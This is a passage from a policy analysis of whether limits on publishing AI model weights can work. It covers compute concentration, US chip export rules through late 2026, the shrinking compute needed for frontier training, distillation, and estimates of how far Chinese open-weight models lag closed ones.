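A training delay can nevertheless protect a later adaptation buffer. If spies steal a model's weights soon after training, they have the capability at once, even if the law restricts publication. Six weeks spent on better security could prevent that while setting progress back by a few days. But any real delay at the frontier gives foreign developers time to catch up if they do not slow down too. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

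That lead may be long enough to prepare some defences against misuse, but Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would require many years of slowdown and therefore probably an international agreement. Toner also limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

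## The view that a few states can act because they control the computing power

An agreement on releasing weights would need far fewer signatories if only a few countries could train frontier models. However permissive a country's laws on publishing weights are, its developers can publish only what they have trained or obtained from someone else. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for months. Some people conclude that the governments controlling those chips can agree among themselves to restrict release, and need not worry much about a country that does not join if it has no large cluster.

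*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) predicts that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. The paper is about building data centres rather than limiting the release of model weights, but a coalition that held most of the world's chips could also agree on rules for releasing them.

The chips are concentrated in a few hands, and US controls keep many of them from China. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a dangerous model will continue to need so many chips.

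### Where the chips are

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The US share is rising, and was 78 per cent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to SunMedia's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. Only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres, open or under construction, are in China, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026).

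Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with Google owning about a quarter of the world total. The companies that train the best-known models mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably more than a million, out of roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold by then.

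A government does not automatically control the chips on its territory, or those its companies own abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count nine positions in the AI supply chain for companies with headquarters in Switzerland but one for activity in Switzerland itself. For Vietnam, the counts are one and four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control.

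The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical inputs: the silicon wafers that become processors, the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory into one unit, and the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processors with data at high speed. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging, while most of the memory comes from South Korea. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Nvidia's designs provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The US foreign direct product rule covers the advanced chips made in the Taiwanese factories, even though the United States does not own them.

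### What one frontier run takes

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 per cent of that in training. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 H100s running for three months.

Epoch's figures for OpenAI suggest that the run would cost about $120 million. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which works out at roughly $1.75 per chip-hour. The only other figure for comparison is very rough. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* equates 10^23 operations with hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which implies hundreds of millions for a run a thousand times larger. Neither estimate includes staff, data or failed experiments. Buying the cluster would cost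 about $1 billion at $30,000 a chip, which is consistent with the "tens of thousands of dollars" in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Many governments can afford a training run of this size, though few start-ups can. The run would occupy less than 2 per cent of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A leading developer uses most of its chips to serve customers or to run the experiments that show how to train the next model. A shortage of chips therefore restricts a country's research and hosted services well before it rules out a single large training run.

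### The chip controls since the diffusion rule

The US government kept its older chip controls when it announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the diffusion rule, and it has since tightened some and loosened others. In April, according to Epoch AI, it had started requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits.

In May 2025 BIS issued its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips along with two other guidance documents. The first covers the training of Chinese models. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), an exporter may need a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to train models with military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses for a Chinese company. Americans who work on such training may need one too. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect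 itself by declining to ask. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for this kind of training even if the company has broken no rule. The second document lists eleven warning signs of diversion. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists some of them, including customers who bought no advanced chips before October 2022 and customers who are evasive about their parent company.

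In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on selling chips to China. Its rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The exporter must certify that US customers will face no delays and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the quantity of that chip sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and several other countries. BIS still presumes denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China and Macau, so a Chinese company is more likely to get H200s for a site in China than for one in Malaysia.

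The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 deals with renting computing power. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) points out that a data centre could therefore rent a Chinese company time on chips that required a licence to ship to China.

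The rule puts the obligation on whoever supplies the chips, and BIS still does not treat the rental itself as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A company based elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

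"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster add that BIS counts linked data centres together, and that a transfer can need a licence if a data centre later changes how it uses the chips. Data centres that already provide this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

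Because of the risk of diversion, advanced chips now need a licence for export to five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers whose ultimate parent company is American are exempt. Factories that make or assemble advanced chips for designers BIS has not approved now have fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS as writing that the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. None of these measures sets conditions on what anyone does with a finished model. A French or Emirati company can rent a cluster that a Chinese company cannot, and then publish the weights.

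### How fast the requirement shrinks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth as many operations as it did the year before. The table applies this rate to a capability that initially needs 10^26 operations, using the chip speed and price given above.

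| Time since the first model | Operations needed | H100s for three months | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 32,000 | $120 million |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | $20 million |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | $3.4 million |

A large cluster is an effective barrier for about a year, but after two years a university consortium could afford the run. This result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If it improved only threefold a year, the two-year figure would be 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about four times higher. At tenfold a year, it would be 10^24.

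The supply of chips is also growing. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that growth means the world's chips could train about 20 times as many models of a given capability each year as the year before.

The November rule's threshold will weaken for the same reason. A Chinese company renting just under 760 H100s today would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so the threshold is comfortably low. If the computation required falls to 2.8 × 10^24 operations in two years, the same rented chips could complete the run in about three and a half months.

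Defenders of the compute view can reply that the performance effect Pilz and colleagues describe may keep the countries with the most chips ahead. They can add that a sixfold gain is available only to developers who know the new methods, that companies keep many of these methods secret, and that discovering them takes a lot of computing power. These replies are persuasive about which countries will lead, but much less so about publication. A holdout can make a dangerous capability public by matching what the leaders could do a year or two earlier, and by then it may be able to learn the methods from papers, former employees of the leading companies or other open models.

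### Kaplan's statement and the trouble with thresholds

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the best direct evidence so far on how little computing power a leading model needs. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He adds that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high and that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese technology news report, says that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that many of the models used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

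In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining, and calls the news "really bad" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, replies that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable.

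If that is right, the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 would still cover the most powerful Claude models but miss most of the others. Nearly two years after BIS predicted that the most advanced models would soon exceed that threshold, a leading AI company was still releasing most of its models below it.

A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep covering models as capable as those that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025. The threshold would need to be about 1.7 × 10^25 in January 2026 and 2.8 × 10^24 in January 2027. By then it would cover any organisation with a few million dollars to spend on chips, which is the problem Toner described with restricting a fixed capability forever. A threshold that stayed at 10^26 would be easier to enforce, because few companies can train at that scale, but it would become a worse and worse guide to which models are dangerous.

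Measuring only pretraining would make the problem worse. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, can account for such gains. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers to do more reinforcement learning. Anthropic would rather set limits using several measures, including tests of the finished model.

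Training compute is still useful as a first filter, because a regulator can learn about a huge training run before it finishes. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But if a law on releasing weights relied only on a compute threshold, it would now miss models at or near the frontier.

### Ways around a shortage of chips

China already has enough chips to train large models without waiting for the computing requirement to fall. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. That total would be enough for about 60 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each, if China used its chips for nothing else.

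Trade statistics are consistent with large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, including differences in how countries record goods in transit. The new licence requirement for Malaysia may close part of this route, but it does not affect chips already in China.

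China's own production is small but still matters. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even with that falling share, Huawei's output would almost double over those two years if Nvidia's grew 2.7-fold a year, as new installed capacity worldwide did in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the leading source of AI computing power in China, mainly because official Nvidia sales stopped after the H20 restriction.

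The January 2026 rule could add a lot more chips to China's supply. IFP, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March and then paused because Beijing had not approved the imports. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that batch would be enough for seven frontier training runs at once. Washington's licensing decisions may affect China's supply as much as smuggling does.

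Renting abroad has been the easiest lawful way for Chinese companies to use the best American chips, and the November rule is the first serious attempt to stop it. Its success will depend on whether data centre operators can identify their customers' ultimate owners, and on how many licences BIS grants. The rule does not restrict holdouts outside the embargoed group, whose companies can still rent as much computing power as they can pay for.

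Distillation, which US officials accuse Moonshot of using for Kimi K3, also reduces the need for chips. A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers can skip some of the experiments the original developer had to run, although it still needs a cluster for training. Chip controls do not address distillation because the stronger model's developer supplies those answers from its own data centres.

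Efficiency gains can be used to estimate roughly how much the shortage holds China back. A developer with a tenth of the computing power that a capability requires can wait for better methods to cut the requirement tenfold, which takes about 1.3 years at the sixfold yearly rate (ln 10 ÷ ln 6). The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China, which corresponds to a delay of 1.1 years. Yet Raschka puts the best Chinese open model only about three months behind. A country's total stock of chips is evidently a poor guide to how far behind its best model will be, partly because one training run uses so little of the total.

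### Who could publish a frontier model

Only developers in the United States and China could publish frontier model weights today. American companies have the leading models and could publish the weights at any time. Chinese developers already publish models that are a few months behind but count as frontier by most definitions. Poleg, using Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. Other countries could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, but none of their developers has yet matched the leaders.

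More countries may join them by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's footnotes give a growth rate of four to five times a year for the largest training runs, based on limited data. If a frontier run takes 10^26 operations now, that rate implies 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years, which would take about 510,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents running for three months. Several planned clusters are larger than that. The sizes below come from a list that Epoch compiled in 2025, mostly by converting announced power capacity into chip counts, so they are very rough.

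| Country | Planned cluster | Estimated H100-equivalents | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Reliance, Jamnagar | 1.1 million | 2027 |
| France | Fluidstack campus | 1.3 million | 2028 |
| South Korea | Site in the south-west | 5.1 million | 2028 |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, second phase | 2.5 million | 2029 |

France and South Korea seem the most plausible newcomers, since both have developers training their own models from scratch and clusters due by 2028. India could have the hardware sooner but has further to go in research. The Emirates would need the earlier phases of their campus to provide enough computing power, and would have to persuade the American companies that help run it to let a local developer use much of that power. Any of these projects could finish late or use its chips for paying customers.

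The compute view is strongest for these four countries. All of them depend on chips that Washington claims authority over, so the United States could make future supplies conditional on limits on publication. It has not tried this, and a government that had spent billions on AI independence would resent the condition. China would be much harder to constrain because it has its own chipmakers and a large stock of chips.

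Reproducing today's frontier capabilities will be far easier than reaching the frontier of 2028. If the sixfold rate holds, in two years about 900 H100s will be enough to reproduce them. Dozens of countries could afford that many, and a developer in any of them that had learned the methods could publish the result.

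## How far behind foreign open models are

If a country stops its developers from publishing a model's weights, the public goes without that model's capabilities only until a developer abroad publishes an equally capable one. At the end of 2026, that developer would almost certainly be Chinese. Estimates of the release lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one, range from about two to eight months. People also disagree about whether Chinese developers could stay this close without American chips and without American models to learn from.

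### The Chinese releases

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, when it was 130 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) lists at least nine more open releases by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai between May 2025 and April 2026. Epoch classes the licences for eight of them as unrestricted.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, called it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it within weeks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes K3 as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

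| Model | Weights public | Parameters | Licence | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | MIT, which allows almost any use | Raschka: 130 days behind |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 744 billion | MIT | CAISI: about 6 months behind |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own, with conditions for large hosting companies | Raschka: 95 days behind |
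| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own | Raschka: 64 days behind |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training added at the end. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 23 October and put the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its Intelligence Index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the top of the index before.

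That had changed by 4 December, when K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

### How researchers measure the lag

Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open model to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, another Artificial Analysis product, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 K3.1 Pro scored 337, which put it 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind Claude Fable 5.

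An open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the date of measurement matters. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. K3 started 95 days behind in July and would have been 195 days behind by 4 November if no better open model had come out. The lag at release measures how long a particular capability stayed closed, so the public waited 64 days for an open model as good as Fable 5.1. The wait for an equal to Claude Fable 5.2, which led the closed models with 368, is still unknown because no open model has matched it.

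Two groups have measured the lag in cybersecurity separately. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, and Barry puts it six to seven months behind on that index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag that summer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models released four to seven months earlier.

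CAISI's method resembles the marking of an exam in which the examiner does not know in advance how hard the questions are. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then finds the date when American models had the same ability as the Chinese model. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

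| Estimate | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cybersecurity | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several fields, including cybersecurity | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
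| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 months on 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the differences arise because evaluators tested different models. K3.1 Pro is newer and better than GLM-5.2, and no evaluator in the table tested both. But the choice of tests can also change the result for a single model.

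Easy tests don't show much of a gap between the models because both score near the maximum. On the three mathematics competitions that CAISI used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese model scored between 96 and 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

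PortBench is also secret, unlike the mathematics tests. A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark by training it on similar problems, or on the benchmark's own problems if they have leaked into the training data, and the model's score then overstates how well it does on new work. V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old in DeepSeek's own results, but in CAISI's tests, some of which were secret, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

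CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly. These steps make it less likely that the American agency's results were biased toward American models. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent study, supports CAISI's findings. It compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on private ones and four to six on public ones. The short lag that Raschka reports may therefore slightly understate how far behind K3.1 Pro is, if Moonshot tuned the model to tests in the index.

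The gap in cybersecurity is harder to summarise with one number. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and asks it to build attacks that exploit them. K3 scored 32 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) notes that the institutes did not name those models. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

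In the other test, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5, but K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If that rate held and attempts were independent, somebody with the weights would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in 22 attempts. A real network would be harder, because the simulation has no defenders and a failed attempt sets off no alarm. Still, a model that is far behind on average can already be capable of the attacks a government worries about.

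Developers can also widen the cyber lag on purpose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the model's weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says it is unusual for a launch announcement to describe how the company measured and reduced a model's ability to write exploits. If the reduction survives fine-tuning by users, K3.1 Pro will be further behind in cybersecurity than in most other fields, and that lag will be a poor measure of what Moonshot could have built.

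Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting models that the public cannot use can make the gap much larger. On the browser test, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use, scored 41. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57. Chinese developers also hold back finished models, if only briefly. Moonshot served K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. A government worried about stolen weights should count the private American models. A government deciding whether to let a company publish a model's weights should compare that model with the ones foreign developers are already running, published or not.

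### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag has shrunk since the first open models, but recent measurements are mixed. AISI measured a lag in cyber capabilities of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag rose slightly, from three months in its October 2025 estimate to four months for the first part of 2026. Raschka's figures for individual releases fell from 130 days for R1 to 64 for K3.1 Pro, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind in 2024.

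Even that figure depends on how the gap is measured. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that open developers closed the gap with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only with Llama 3.1 405B, which came out more than a year later. The comparison normalises scores on four benchmarks to the best score at the time, and a different four would presumably have given a different date.

Straight-line forecasts have done badly. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects better explains why the gap neither closes nor grows very large. Its review of open models argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that the long-term outcome depends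 more on economics than on ability, since revenue pays for the next model.

Chinese models have clearly become more competitive on price. In 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American models. By the following spring, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

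### How far Chinese progress depends on the United States

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in a post on X of building Kimi K3 with restricted chips and help from American models. According to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026), Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. In his view, Moonshot had broken both US export rules and the American companies' terms of service.

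The post is specific about the chips and the country, which suggests that the government had some information. But it includes no records that would let an outsider check the claim, and the official's use of "likely" indicates that the link between the chips and the training is an inference. Feng reports that Moonshot has not said which chips it trained K3 on, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* model card lists the training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed. Alibaba and Huawei have made K3 run on Chinese chips, but running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

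Whether Moonshot broke the law in Thailand would depend on how it got access. The United States bars sales of the GB300 to Chinese companies, but before the November 2026 rule they could generally rent time on such chips abroad.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House about the remedy. According to Stan, he thinks the answer is to embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington agreed. Two days after the accusation, Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter. According to Huxiu's summary, the signatories regard lawful distillation as an important technique that the government should not restrict across the board. They accept that illicit extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, and want narrow legal and commercial rules to deal with it.

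Moonshot probably had too little time with Fable 5 for the model's answers to have shaped most of K3's training, although it could have used them in a last round of fine-tuning. By Raschka's count, Fable 5 became publicly available on about 9 June, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Anthropic had switched Fable off for 18 of the 37 days in between because of the Commerce Department's order. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had less than three weeks to collect answers and train on them. It could have collected answers from older Claude models for much longer, and Anthropic had accused Chinese laboratories of distillation well before Fable existed.

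K3's weak results in cybersecurity may be a further clue. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Hosted American models refuse many requests to write attacks, so their answers would contain few examples for a student model to learn from. But a model trained mainly on ordinary programming would show the same pattern.

Training compute gives a rougher indication. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10^25, which it marks as speculative. The two models have similar scores on Epoch's index, 148 and 150, with overlapping margins of error. Moonshot therefore got close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the six months or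 so between the releases accounts for a factor of about 2.3. The remaining factor of five could come from distillation, tuning to benchmarks, unusually good engineering, or a mistake in the estimate for GPT-5.

Evidence also suggests that Moonshot can make progress on its own. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement over K3 to reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. On a test of realistic programming work, the company reports 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro, 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. These are the developer's own figures, but Artificial Analysis also placed K3.1 Pro above GPT-6 Astra. A model would not normally surpass another just by copying its answers.

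American developers also borrow from Chinese models. Huxiu cites the head of the software company Replit as saying that Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, trained its open model Inkling with help from Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. Kimi's weights were public, so Thinking Machines did not have to evade any restrictions. Relying on other developers' models seems to be normal in the industry, and it would be surprising if Chinese developers did not do it too.

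### Distillation as a way around withheld weights

A law against publishing weights does not stop distillation, because distillation doesn't require access to the weights. A developer that wants to learn from a closed model opens accounts, perhaps many of them and through intermediaries in other countries. It sends the model a large set of problems and trains its own model on the answers that pass some check. It can also have the closed model grade its own model's attempts. At every step, the developer uses the service roughly as a large customer does.

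The new model learns only from the answers the closed model gives. If The Decoder's suggestion about cybersecurity is right, a refusal filter on a hosted model denies help to attackers and also keeps examples out of the training data of later open models. For a dangerous skill, the filter might then matter more than keeping the weights secret.

How much a government could achieve by restricting hosted access depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on American models, which is disputed. If they rely on them heavily, their progress depends on when those models go on sale, and limiting a new model to vetted users for the first few months would delay foreign open models by roughly as long. If they rely on them only a little, American companies would lose customers and the restriction would gain very little time. The evidence so far fits moderate dependence, with distillation saving Chinese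 developers some months of work that they could otherwise do themselves.

### What a short lag implies for the four views

The lag is the best factual support for the view that national limits only move release abroad. On 4 November 2026 anyone could download a model about as good as the closed frontier of early September, and no American limit on publication would have prevented it. The best American open model was weaker than K3.1 Pro, so banning it would have kept no general ability from the public. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, drew a similar conclusion about cybersecurity in June. That was premature, given how badly K3 did on the browser attacks a month later, but perhaps not by much, since Lee reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Foreign developers' dependence on American models somewhat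 weakens the view that limits only move release abroad, because it makes those developers a less independent source of the same capability.

People who want governments to spread open weights can point to Amazon's Ergo. It was the best American open model when it came out on 1 December, but it was about three months behind a Chinese model that had been free to download for four weeks. A foreign ministry or start-up choosing on quality would pick the Chinese one. But any such lead is short, because competitors catch up quickly. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta among those that K3.1 Pro overtook at its launch. A country that hopes to gain influence from having the best open model therefore has to keep funding new ones.

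Supporters of a limited delay can expect a national limit to gain at most as much time as the lag, which estimates put at two to eight months, depending on the skill. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shorter lag in cyber skills leaves defenders less time to prepare. A limit aimed at one dangerous skill should be judged by the lag for that skill, which private tests measure better than the public benchmarks that developers advertise.

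The argument over Kimi K3 matters most for the compute view, which holds that control of chips gives a few states control over what others can publish. Chinese developers are a few months behind with about a seventh of the American computing power, so four years of chip controls appear to have achieved little. If Kratsios is right, though, Chinese developers used restricted chips despite the controls. The November rule tightened the controls both for Thailand and for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, so if those chips were essential, the next generation of Chinese models should fall further behind. If the lag is still two or three months at the end of 2027 and the new rules have been enforced, the compute view will be hard to defend.

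## Whether developers and publication really move

A limit on publishing weights would achieve little if the developers it restrained could move abroad. In the earlier example of ten developers, restraining six of them cut the chance of a release from 65 to 34 per cent. If one of the six moves abroad and is no more likely to publish than the other unrestrained developers, the chance rises only to 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5). But a developer that leaves in order to publish will almost certainly do so, and one such departure would cancel the limit's whole effect.

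People who predict that AI development will move abroad may mean that a company will emigrate with its staff, train its models in another country, or publish finished weights from there. These moves differ greatly in cost, speed, and how much of the old country's law still applies afterwards.

### What each move involves

A company can register in another country with some paperwork, but US export controls still apply to items of US origin anywhere in the world. To move development, the company's researchers would have to emigrate, and the company would have to export its existing weights or leave them behind. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as releasing it, even in a conversation abroad. If a new rule put training methods on the control list, an American engineer who moved to Singapore could therefore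 need a licence to explain them to foreign colleagues there.

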